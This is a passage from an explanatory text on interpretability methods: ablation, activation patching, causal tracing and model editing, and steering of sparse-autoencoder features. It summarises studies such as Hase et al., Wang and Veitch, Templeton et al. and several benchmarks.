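A common method of removing information, iterative null space projection, often fails this check. It trains a linear probe, deletes the directions the probe uses, and repeats until no linear probe succeeds. Nonlinear probes can still recover the property afterwards. Deleting a direction also changes how the network represents every other property whose direction overlaps with it, and some overlap is unavoidable under superposition. In the earlier network that stores bridges, chess and Arabic script in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart, deleting the bridge direction changes the vector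 for chess from $(-0.5, 0.87)$ to $(0, 0.87)$ and reduces its chess readout from 1 to 0.75.

Nobody can train probes for every other property, so Harding treats the procedure as an ideal that experiments approximate. Researchers can control for the properties that appear in rival explanations and keep the change to the activation as small as possible. They can also compare the side effects of this change with those of random changes of the same size. If two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention can separate them, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which one the activation represents.

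### Ablation, patching and interchange

Most studies use simpler interventions. The simplest is ablation, whose effect depends on whether researchers replace the component's activation with zero or with its average over a dataset. If the activation always lies between 8 and 10, setting it to zero gives the later layers a value they have never received, and any resulting damage may only reflect how unusual that value is. Setting it to 9 removes the activation's variation across inputs while keeping it within its usual range. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the two replacements as different doses of one intervention.

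Activation patching takes the replacement from another run of the network. A researcher might run it once on a normal input and once on a corrupted one, then copy a component's activation from the normal run into the corrupted run. Barez and colleagues measure the result as

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{M_{\text{patched}}-M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{normal}}-M_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where $M$ is a score for the behaviour. If the probability of the right answer is 0.9 in the normal run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.7 after patching, recovery is 0.75. The score can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and it becomes unstable when the two runs differ little. In the bracket networks, patching the activation at the closing bracket recovered nothing before the second layer's attention module and everything after it, so the network had found the matching bracket by that point.

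An interchange intervention swaps activations between two ordinary inputs to test a hypothesis about what a component holds. Suppose a researcher thinks a component holds the sum inside the parentheses when a network computes $(3+4)\times 2$. Replacing its activation with the one from $(5+1)\times 3$ should then change the answer from 14 to $6\times 2=12$. This is a demanding prediction, because 12 is not the answer to either problem. A related method, causal scrubbing, swaps in activations that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is correct. An activation from $(6+1)\times 3$ should leave the answer at 14, because the sum is still 7.

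These methods work best with artificial inputs, where it is easy to find pairs that differ in only one respect. Harding adds that the methods assume the network represented the second input correctly. If it had represented $5+1$ as 7, the swap would leave the answer at 14 and the component would seem irrelevant.

A patch can also change the output as predicted even though the network doesn't normally use the affected pathway for the task. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that patching only a subspace of an activation can switch on a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs.

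### Necessity, sufficiency and causal specificity

Barez and colleagues turn the results of interventions into three scores. Let $M(B)$ be the network's average performance on a behaviour $B$, such as its accuracy on sums. Let $M_{-S}(B)$ be its performance after ablating a set of components $S$, and $M_{S}(B)$ its performance after replacing everything outside $S$ with reference values. Then

$$\text{necessity}=1-\frac{M_{-S}(B)}{M(B)},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{M_{S}(B)}{M(B)},$$

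$$\text{specificity}=\frac{|M(B)-M_{-S}(B)|}{\sum_{B'}|M(B')-M_{-S}(B')|},$$

where the sum covers the target behaviour and a list of control behaviours.

A hypothetical network gets 90% of sums, 80% of subtractions and 70% of translations right. Components A and B both compute sums, and either can do so without the other. Component C carries information from the input to the rest of the network. The table shows the network's accuracy under different interventions.

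| Set $S$ | Sums, $S$ removed | Subtractions, $S$ removed | Translations, $S$ removed | Sums, only $S$ working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| B | 90% | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| A and B | 0% | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A and C | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81% |

These figures give the following scores for addition:

| Set $S$ | Necessity | Sufficiency | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
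| A | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| B | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 |

A and B each score zero on necessity, but the pair scores one. C also scores one, and differs from the pair only in its low specificity. The pair has a sufficiency of zero because it cannot add numbers that never reach it. A and C together are nearly sufficient, but removing them also ruins everything else the network does. No set in the table scores highly on all three measures. Barez and colleagues note that real circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

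A component whose removal reduces the network from perfect accuracy to guessing has a necessity of only 0.5 if guessing gives 50% accuracy. Specificity depends on the list of controls. Without subtraction on the list, the pair's specificity would be 1, and with no controls, every component that had any effect would score 1. Barez and colleagues also recommend repeating the necessity and sufficiency tests on random sets of components of the same size, since removing any five heads may do some damage.

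### Finding redundant components

Attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small are a real example of redundancy. The model can complete "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". Researchers have identified three heads, called name movers, that are mainly responsible for copying the right name to the output. They also identified eight backup heads that matter more when the name movers are removed.

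Testing every pair of the model's 144 heads would require 10,296 experiments, and larger groups would require far more. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a shortcut, which is to remove the three name movers first and then measure how much this increases the effect of removing each remaining head. Ranking heads by this increase separated the eight backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.94. Ranking them by the effect of removing each one from the intact network gave 0.60, not much better than guessing. The shortcut works only if the researcher already knows the primary components.

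*Every Ablation Is a Dose* offers another explanation for some apparent repair. Suppose a name mover adds 4 to the score of the right name, and a second head responds by subtracting 1, leaving 3. Removing the name mover also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 4. The smaller drop looks like partial repair, even though no component has taken over the name mover's work. A researcher can distinguish the two cases by removing the second head from the intact network. The score would rise if that head were subtracting from it, but not if the head were an inactive backup.

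### Transferring a computation to another prompt

A component can pass several of these tests without carrying the concept in a form that works in other prompts. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Quirke tested whether removing a head damages the behaviour, whether a probe can read the task from the head's activation, whether restoring the original activation in the same prompt repairs the damage, and whether moving the activation to another prompt also moves the computation.

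The models answered short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a set of five heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers by 1.875 for questions about times and by at most 0.486 for any other kind of question. Restoring the leading head's activation while the model processed the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, compared with only 6% when it was restored at the answer. This head therefore seemed a good candidate for signalling which operation to perform.

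Quirke then copied the head's activation from a prompt about adding times into a matching prompt about subtraction. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, less than the rise of 1.338 in a control where both prompts required the same computation. The log-probability of wrong answers in the same format rose too. The head was apparently supplying general information about the prompt, and the patch had not transferred addition.

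Eight heads or sets of heads, from all three models, could repair damage while the model processed the prompt, but none passed the transfer test. The patches had almost no effect, pushed in the wrong direction, or did no better than the controls. The full test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and question type.

Quirke also tried the method on known cases, because these failures would mean little if it could never detect a transferable computation. Adding a vector that encodes a task raised Qwen's success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified a different task, which was the condition under which the heads were tested. In a tiny transformer trained on addition and subtraction, a similar intervention overrode the instruction in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best control, but only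 in one of three training runs. The other two runs had not formed a strong signal to transfer. Quirke concludes that the results don't rule out a transferable state in these models, since it may lie in components or settings that the study did not test.

A head that is necessary for answering questions about times may still meet Harding's conditions despite a failed transfer, because those conditions concern a particular task. The failure counts against the stronger claim that the head represents addition in general, because a representation of addition should still mean addition in a subtraction prompt.

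### Tracing and editing facts

Researchers have also treated successful edits as evidence of location. If changing one part of a network changes its output about the Eiffel Tower, that part seems to store the edited fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this reasoning on the language model GPT-J.

Hase and colleagues located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one of their examples, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations a few layers at a time, and the layers whose restoration raises the probability again appear to hold the fact. To edit a fact, Hase and colleagues mainly used ROME, which changes one weight matrix in a chosen MLP layer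 so that the model gives a new answer.

Hase et al. (2023) compared causal tracing and editing for 652 facts. If facts are easiest to change where tracing finds them, edits should have worked best at layers with large tracing effects. At layer 6, the default for the editing method ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

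This is partly because ROME almost always works. On average, it achieved at least 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held for other editing methods and goals, including erasing and strengthening facts. In these tests, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, which left more to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite the noise, which closely resembles tracing.

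Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows which activations carry a fact during inference, whereas editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. An edit to another layer can override what those layers contribute, so a successful edit is not evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

### Optimal edits at random locations

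Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked whether an optimal edit could provide evidence of location. They started from inference-time intervention, a method Li and colleagues had used to make a language model more truthful. The model, Alpaca-7B, has 1,024 attention heads. A probe on each head is trained to distinguish true answers from false ones, and the 16 heads with the most accurate probes count as the location of truthfulness. To edit a head, the method takes the difference between the head's average activations on true and false answers and adds a multiple of it to the head's output.

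Wang and Veitch first compared these 16 heads with 16 random sets of the same size. They scored the model's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The score multiplied truthfulness by informativeness, so the model couldn't do well by refusing to answer. Editing the selected heads gave much higher scores ($p = 1.6\times10^{-8}$), while editing random heads often had no noticeable effect.

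This result is weaker evidence that the selected heads are special than it appears, because the comparison with random heads was unfair. The method calculates its edits from the same activations that it uses to choose the heads. At a head where the probe does badly, the difference between the two averages may be mostly noise, so the edit would be poor even if a better one existed there. A weak edit at a random head therefore doesn't show that the head is a worse place to edit. Showing that would require comparing the best edit at each head.

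Wang and Veitch searched for the best edit by training. TruthfulQA provides pairs of true and false answers, which is the kind of data developers use to train models towards preferred responses. The training method, IPO, adjusts the model to minimise

$$\sum_i\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)/\pi_0(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)/\pi_0(y_i^-\mid x_i)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2,$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities before and after the change, $y_i^+$ and $y_i^-$ are the true and false answers to question $x_i$, and $\tau$ sets a target. The loss is lowest when training has raised the true answer's probability, relative to the false one's, by a fixed factor.

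They then restricted the change to chosen heads. Let $o$ be the combined output of all the heads in a layer, and $W_h$ the matrix that carries head $h$'s output into the residual stream. The edit adds

$$\langle a,o\rangle\sum_{h\in S}W_h b_h$$

to the residual stream. The vectors $b_h$ determine what the edit adds through each head in the chosen set $S$, and the dot product $\langle a,o\rangle$ determines how strongly. Training finds both $a$ and $b_h$. The original method has the same form, but with a fixed strength and with the difference between averages in place of $b_h$.

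As a benchmark, Wang and Veitch trained an edit that could use every head, and it improved the model far more than inference-time intervention had. An edit limited to the 16 selected heads did about as well as this benchmark, but edits limited to the random sets, which had looked useless before, often did too. Without the results from the random sets, matching the benchmark would have been the strongest evidence for localisation that an edit could give.

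An edit to 16 heads might succeed wherever those heads are, so Wang and Veitch also trained edits at 24 single heads chosen at random. Edits at five of these heads were as effective as the benchmark, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, edits at around 200 of the model's heads would work equally well, so a successful edit at one of them does not show that this head is where the model represents truthfulness.

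The selected heads' only remaining advantage was that editing them improved the model's scores on multiple-choice questions slightly more than editing random heads did. They may therefore have some special connection to how the model ranks given answers, though Wang and Veitch do not consider this result rigorous evidence of localisation.

### When an edit is informative

A successful edit therefore shows only that editing that component can change the behaviour. Each head adds a vector to the residual stream, and training can find a vector that pushes later layers towards true answers whatever the head normally does. Similarly, a researcher could train an edit to an unrelated component that made the network answer "8" to $3+4$, but that wouldn't mean the component normally computes sums.

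These results do not show that truthfulness has no location in the model. Wang and Veitch did not remove any heads, so they did not test whether the model normally relies on a few of them. They studied only one concept in one model, and training may not have found the best possible edits. The edits were also not fully local to the chosen heads. The strength $\langle a,o\rangle$ depends on the output of every head in the layer, so even a "single-head" edit could use information from the other 31. Repeating the experiment with a fixed strength would show how much the edits rely on this information.

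A failed edit is ambiguous too, because the researcher may have edited the wrong place or the rest of the network may have counteracted the change. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) traces sign errors in language models' arithmetic to a small group of layers. In Qwen, other layers counteract the ones that write a minus sign. Steering does not alter this counteracting effect, and it only partly succeeded in changing correct negative answers.

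An edit is evidence for a proposed location when it works better there than at other locations. A fair comparison would use the same number of components, the same training and the same limit on edit size at every location. For example, if the best edit at a proposed set of attention heads beat the best edits at 99 of 100 random sets, that would be evidence that the proposed heads have a special influence on the behaviour, whereas beating only half of the random sets would not.

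Even a clearly successful result would show only that the heads can influence the output, not what they do in ordinary use. To show what they do in ordinary use, the researcher has to remove the heads and their backups, and swap in activations that the heads produce on ordinary inputs instead of vectors found by training. To claim that the whole concept is in those heads, the researcher must also show that removing them does more damage than removing other sets of heads of the same size.

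## What happens when SAE features are changed

Researchers can ablate, swap and steer SAE features much as they do attention heads, but they first have to compute a feature's activation with the SAE, because the network does not compute it itself. They then change that activation and convert the change back into an activation vector the network can use.

### Intervening on one feature

The usual procedure has four steps:

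1. Encode: pause inference at the SAE's layer and use the encoder to turn the activation vector $h$ into the feature activations $z$.
2. Change: replace one activation $z_i$ with a chosen value $v$.
3. Decode: turn the changed $z$ back into an activation vector.
4. Restore the error: add $h-\hat h$, the part of the original vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and continue inference.

The decoder only adds up directions, so everything except the changed feature cancels out. If $\phi_i$ is the feature's direction, the network receives

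$$\tilde h = h + (v-z_i)\,\phi_i .$$

In the earlier example with features for bridges, chess and Arabic script, the SAE encoded $h=(2, 0.1)$ as $z=(2,0,0)$ and reconstructed it as $(2,0)$, an error of $(0, 0.1)$. Setting the bridge feature to 0 and adding the error back gives $(0, 0.1)$. Leaving the bridge feature at 2 and setting the chess feature to 3 adds $3\times(-0.5, 0.87)$ to $h$, which gives $(0.5, 2.71)$.

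Without the fourth step, the network would receive a different vector even if the researcher left every feature alone, and the effects of the SAE's errors would look like effects of the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem differently. It measures a feature's effect by running the network on two reconstructions, one with the feature and one without it, so the error is missing from both. Restoring the error keeps the network closer to ordinary inference, but the error may also carry information about the concept, which ablating the feature does not remove.

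The choice of $v$ determines the kind of test. Setting $v$ to zero ablates the feature, setting it to the feature's activation on another input is an interchange intervention, and setting it to a large value steers the output. Some researchers steer by adding a fixed amount to the activation instead of setting it. Adding 10 to an activation of 2 gives 12, for example, while setting the activation to 10 gives the same value on every input.

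### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration of steering in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. For each feature they examined closely, they tried to show that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active and that intervening on the feature produces relevant behaviour. These claims are close to Freiesleben's two conditions, except that the first concerns precision, not recall.

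*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the bridge feature was fixed at ten times its highest observed activation. This supports part of the functional-role condition by showing that raising the feature changes how the concept appears in the output. It is better evidence than Wang and Veitch's edits, which they trained to produce the desired output. The SAE learned the bridge direction only by reconstructing activations, so its training did not reward text about bridges.

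Setting the feature to ten times its maximum activation doesn't show what it does at ordinary strengths, because that is far outside the range that later layers normally receive. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the label fits only when the feature is very active. By Anthropic's ratings, the median text on which the feature was active was irrelevant to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues note that the feature also activates more weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Testing the feature's ordinary role would require ablating it on questions about the bridge and checking whether the answers got worse.

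The examples were also not typical, because Templeton and colleagues chose features with straightforward interpretations. Anthropic's follow-up, *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), described these first steering experiments as qualitative.

### Comparison with a dictionary built from labels

To judge how well SAE features control a network, it helps to know how much control is possible. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) estimated this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* for the name task described earlier, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with whichever of two names has appeared only once. Earlier research suggested that the model relies on three attributes of the prompt: the name it should predict, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

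Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary with one vector for each value of each attribute. The vector for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation on prompts where this is true, minus the average on all prompts:

$$u_{\text{answer}=\text{Mary}}=\mathbb{E}[h\mid \text{answer}=\text{Mary}]-\mathbb{E}[h].$$

An activation is then approximately the overall average plus three such vectors. To change the answer from Mary to Anna, one subtracts Mary's vector and adds Anna's. This dictionary is built using labels, which makes it a benchmark for SAEs, which learn their directions without labels.

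The comparison had three parts:

- Sufficiency and necessity: they replaced the activations of groups of attention heads with reconstructions and measured how far the model still preferred the right name. They then did the reverse, keeping only the average activation and the reconstruction error.
- Control: they changed one attribute by removing one SAE feature and adding another. An edit succeeded if the model predicted the same next token as it did with an activation from a prompt that really had the new attribute.
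- Interpretability: they used F1 to compare each feature's activity with the attributes and with combinations of them.

An SAE could pass the control test without separating the attributes. If it had a separate feature for every combination of names and positions, swapping two such features would replace the whole activation instead of one attribute. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

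SAEs trained on prompts from the name task did well on sufficiency and necessity, but SAEs trained on general web text did not. Standard ReLU SAEs were markedly worse than the labelled dictionary on control, even when trained on the task. Gated and top-k SAEs came close to the dictionary, especially when the search could use any active feature, not only those that best matched the attribute. Many features did match an attribute or a combination of attributes with an F1 above 0.8.

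Two other tasks show a similar contrast. In one, GPT-2 small had to continue sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1715 to the year 17" with a later year. Swapping two features of a task-trained SAE gave the same prediction as patching in the full activation 90% of the time, compared with 38% without intervention. The other task used a small model trained on children's stories and SAEs trained on the same general data. Changing up to eight features did not reproduce the full effect of the labelled vectors.

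The good results for SAEs therefore come from favourable conditions. The training prompts followed a few templates, and the top-k SAEs could use exactly three features at a time, matching the number of attributes. Features from an SAE trained on ordinary text have to cover far more concepts.

Even under these conditions, an SAE can miss a concept that the network uses. One attention head's query vectors, which help determine where it attends, held both the right name and the repeated name. Removing either changed the model's preference by a similar amount. Yet in the best of the SAEs that Makelov and colleagues tried, 85% of right names had a feature with an F1 of at least 0.5, compared with 10% of repeated names. The vectors for right names were slightly longer, and when the researchers shortened them, the SAEs learned more features for repeated names. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations,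 so it is more likely to learn features for concepts that make up more of the activation, even when other concepts matter equally to the output.

### Side effects on other concepts

Changing a feature can alter the intended concept but also affect others, in which case the feature lacks causal specificity. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this using generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They could also control how often two properties, such as scientific subjects and positive sentiment, occurred together. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

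The features looked well separated when judged by correlation. Most carried information about only one of the four concepts, although each concept was spread over many features. Adding features to a probe kept helping substantially until it had at least ten.

Mueller and colleagues then chose, for each value of a concept, the feature with the largest estimated effect on it, and set that feature to five times its maximum activation. Probes on the last layer measured how far this changed every concept. Let $\Delta_j(f_i)$ be the change in the log-probability of value $j$ when they steered with the feature chosen for value $i$. They defined

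$$\text{selectivity}_i=\frac{|\Delta_i(f_i)|}{\sum_{j}|\Delta_j(f_i)|},\qquad \text{independence}_i=\frac{|\Delta_i(f_i)|}{\sum_{j}|\Delta_i(f_j)|},$$

where the sums cover the values of the other concepts. Selectivity is low when the feature for science also changes tense or sentiment. Independence is low when features for other concepts also change science.

Steering usually changed the intended concept in the right direction, but it also changed other concepts. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in 11 of the 12 reported combinations of model, SAE type and training data. A selectivity of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. If that total includes every value of the other concepts, it has seven to nine terms, so a typical side effect would be about half the size of the intended one. A few features did much better, and the best score in the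 results table was 2.74. Making two concepts occur together more often in the SAE's training data had little effect on these results.

The features nevertheless passed another test. Mueller and colleagues call two features disjoint if steering both at once has the same effect as adding up their separate effects. A hypothetical pair of features shows how this differs from independence:

| Intervention | Change in log-odds of science | Change in log-odds of positive sentiment |
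|---|---|---|
| Steer the science feature | +2 | +1 |
| Steer the sentiment feature | +0.5 | +3 |
| Steer both | +2.5 | +4 |

In the experiments, the summed effects of changing two features separately predicted the effect of changing them together, with $R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00. The features are therefore disjoint, but they are not independent, because changing either one also affects the other's concept.

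Mueller and colleagues take this to mean that the features act on separate subspaces. Additivity is weak evidence, because if the later layers were linear, the effects of any two changes would add up, even changes along the same direction. But the result makes side effects predictable. In the hypothetical example, if effects scale with steering strength, one could largely cancel the science feature's effect on sentiment by also steering the sentiment feature slightly downwards.

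The experiment used simple sentences and only four concepts, so it cannot show how common such side effects are in ordinary text. It does show that a feature's correlations with labels poorly predict what else will change when someone steers it.

### Features that one output ignores and another uses

A feature can also track a concept well but have no effect on the network's prediction. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) reports this in PolarBERT, a transformer that processes flashes of light recorded by the IceCube detector in Antarctic ice. The network summarises each event as a vector of 256 numbers. A small output network, called a head (unrelated to attention heads), then predicts the direction the neutrino came from.

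One feature in a 1,024-feature SAE trained on these summary vectors was active on bright events with little noise. It separated them from dim, noisy events with an AUROC of 0.91. The AUROC was still 0.79 when Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues compared events similar in brightness, number of pulses and direction.

Removing this feature increased the error in the predicted direction by only 0.03 degrees, about as much as removing unrelated features that were active equally often. Replacing the whole summary vector with its average changed the predicted direction by 56 degrees. Setting the feature to its usual clean-event value in noisy events had no effect.

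These negative results are unusually strong. The direction head receives only the summary vector, so the information cannot reach it by another route. Other features did not seem to act as backups either, because removing all 194 features that became less active as noise increased also had no effect. The single-feature result held in all four SAEs trained from different random starting points, and the group result held in three.

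Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second head on the same summary vectors to predict how large the error in direction would be. It used the features that the direction head had ignored:

| Features removed | Change in direction error | Change in predicted log error |
|---|---|---|
| The bright, clean feature | +0.03° | +0.31 |
| 194 features for clean events | −0.02° | +0.78 |
| 135 features for noisy events | −0.01° | −0.085 |

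A change of +0.31 multiplies one plus the predicted error in degrees by about 1.36. The signs also make sense, since the head predicts a larger error without the features for clean events.

A component's functional role therefore depends on which output is measured. This supports Harding's decision to tie representation to a task. The network probably learned to encode brightness during pretraining, when it had to predict the total charge recorded in each event. A probe recovered the charge slightly better before the network was fine-tuned to predict directions than afterwards.

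Choosing features by how well they match concepts would also have missed one that mattered for predicting direction. This feature tended to become more active with brightness but failed the tests for representing it. Setting it to zero increased the direction error by 15 degrees on bright, clean events and 11 degrees on dim, clean ones. Raising it above its natural value also made predictions worse, so it seems to keep the summary vector in its normal range rather than pass brightness information to the direction head.

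### Effects that depend on the context

Ablating a feature always removes a multiple of the same direction from the activation. But later layers process the result together with the rest of the text, so the effect on the output can vary between prompts. Hoang and colleagues measured this variation in Gemma-2-2B, using three types of SAE with about 65,000 features each.

Hoang and colleagues compared two groups of features. Value-like features are tied to stable information, such as the country a city is in. Pointer-like features support an operation on whatever text is in the prompt, such as finding a repeated sequence of words and copying the word that followed it the first time. To find pointer-like features, they looked for ones that were active on at least 90% of the prompts in a task, regardless of the words in those prompts.

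Groups of these pointer-like features affected the network's output. In one task, the prompt assigned made-up labels to pairs of words, and the model had to give the right label for a new list. Removing nine features of a top-k SAE lowered accuracy from 100% to 18%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 94% on average.

Hoang and colleagues then removed each feature separately in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If a feature always promoted the same tokens, these changes would point in roughly the same direction across contexts. Only three of 239 pointer-like features met this standard. Of the 80 features whose effects could be classified, 74 had effects in many different directions. One would expect this from a copying feature, since copying "apple" and copying "car" require different output tokens.

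Value-like features were more regular, but few had one consistent effect. Depending on the SAE, 14% to 36% of those with enough data had effects that varied along a small number of directions. Only 25 of 10,632 had effects that pointed consistently in one direction. These figures may understate how consistent country features are, because the selection method chose as many as 12,900 features from one SAE, many of which may have little to do with countries.

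The pointer-like features are a problem for definitions under which a concept should appear in the output, such as Ronge and colleagues' definition, because a copying feature has no fixed topic that could appear there. It can still meet Freiesleben's broader condition, because removing it can change how copying affects the prediction.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why the same direction can steer one prompt and fail on another. Let $p$ be the model's probabilities for the next token, and let $r$ be a vector with 1 for each token associated with the concept and 0 for every other token. Suppose a small step along a direction changes the tokens' scores by $s$. The probability of the concept's tokens then changes by approximately

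$$\sigma_p(s)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r,s),$$

where $\sigma_p$ and $\mathrm{Corr}_p$ are the standard deviation and correlation over the vocabulary, weighted by $p$. Shafran and Geva name the three factors:

- Capacity, $\sigma_p(s)$, is how much the step changes the output at all.
- Responsiveness, $\sigma_p(r)$, equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ if the concept's tokens have total probability $q$. It is highest when $q$ is 0.5 and close to zero when the concept is very unlikely or almost certain.
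- Alignment, $\mathrm{Corr}_p(r,s)$, is how well the change favours the concept's tokens over others. If it is negative, the step makes the concept less likely.

Suppose a step raises the scores of all bridge-related tokens by 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged, so alignment is 1. The step raises the total probability of these tokens by about 0.016 if it starts at 0.2, but by only about 0.0001 if it starts at 0.001.

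Shafran and Geva tested this account with 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it. While the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. The best direction for a concept also changed with the context, and in most of the models the best directions for two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2.

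One example is the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". Adding a direction for green at the word "green" raised the probability of the answer "green" 3.2 times as much as adding it at the end of the prompt. Adding it at the end affected the output more overall, but a much smaller share of that effect favoured "green".

They tested directions from probes and from differences between averages, not SAE features. The same equation applies to SAE features, since steering with one also adds a fixed direction. The equation may help explain why features respond so differently to steering, but confirming this would require an experiment that measures the three factors for SAE features.

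### SAE features against neurons and supervised directions

Two benchmarks compare SAE features with alternatives on the same tasks. One part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a method can locate a variable that a network uses, such as which option is correct in a multiple-choice question. The method proposes a location and a set of features, and the benchmark tests them with interchange interventions.

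Distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses supervision to find a suitable subspace, did best on the benchmark. SAE features did no better than individual neurons. The comparison with DAS is somewhat unfair to SAEs, because DAS trains on the kind of swap that the benchmark scores, while an SAE only learns to reconstruct activations. Neurons have no such advantage, so the failure to beat them is the more serious result for SAEs. In a later competition on the same benchmark, reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), methods that used nonlinear functions during training improved substantially on earlier ones.

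The other benchmark, *AxBench* (2025), tests steering, and SAEs did worse on it than simple baselines. According to *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model gives each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0. A fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge to a question about cooking would get 2 for the concept and for fluency, but could get 0 for the instruction and therefore 0 overall.

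Poor choices of feature may explain some of this gap. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three language models and measured how well automated labels fitted each SAE's features and how well those features steered the model. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means that the SAE with better-fitting labels in a pair also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

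They then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence about the next token. This improved steering scores by an average of 53% over the best earlier selection method. Among SAEs compared on these selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering disappeared, so a clear label is a poor reason to choose a feature for steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that *AxBench* underestimated SAEs. When they used supervision to select and label the features, steering came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights. Even when they selected features using only interpretability measures, the features had surprisingly strong effects on the concepts in their labels.

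These results suggest that SAE dictionaries contain better steering features than the original comparison found. But supervised selection requires examples of the concept, and anyone with such examples can also compute a direction from them without an SAE. An SAE has a clearer advantage when nobody knows which concepts to look for, although any feature found this way still has to pass the same causal tests.

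## A test of both conditions on the same SAE features

Most of the studies described so far tested either what activates an SAE feature or what changing it does. Ronge and colleagues tested both for the same features, to see whether Anthropic's results for Claude 3 Sonnet also hold in an open model. They interpret Freiesleben's two conditions as requiring that a "coffee" feature activate reliably on mentions of coffee, and that steering with it add such mentions to the model's text or remove them.

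### Model, features and steering strengths

The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the SAEs came from a public collection that He, Shu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Llama Scope*. Ronge and colleagues used one SAE for the residual stream after each of the 32 layers. Each SAE had 32,768 features, for a total of about a million. OpenAI's o4-mini had labelled each feature based on texts that activated it.

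Ronge and colleagues picked features by hand. They began with a coffee feature as a counterpart to the bridge feature, then added other coffee features and some with unrelated or odd labels. Their tables show steering results for 18 features. Each result is a single continuation of up to 70 tokens, sampled with a fixed random seed at a steering strength between −50 and 50.

The main text describes the strength as multiplying the feature's existing output, while the appendix describes it as multiplying the feature's direction. The appendix's description fits the results better, because multiplying the output of a coffee feature that was inactive on a prompt would leave it inactive at any strength. A strength of 5 therefore probably adds five times the feature's direction to the activation vector.

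### Activation on the concept

The main coffee feature, in layer 18, matched its label well. In a paragraph about a barista, it was active on words such as "coffee" and "espresso", but not on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema". It was also active on coffee terms in German and Japanese translations. On 16 sentences in four groups, ordered from physics to cappuccino, its activation rose from each group to the next. Features for regret, hypothetical statements and lists also matched their labels.

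A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" failed on both precision and recall. It was active on the token "coff", which occurs in "coffins" as well as "coffeeshop". It was inactive on the barista paragraph because Llama treats "coffee" as a single token.

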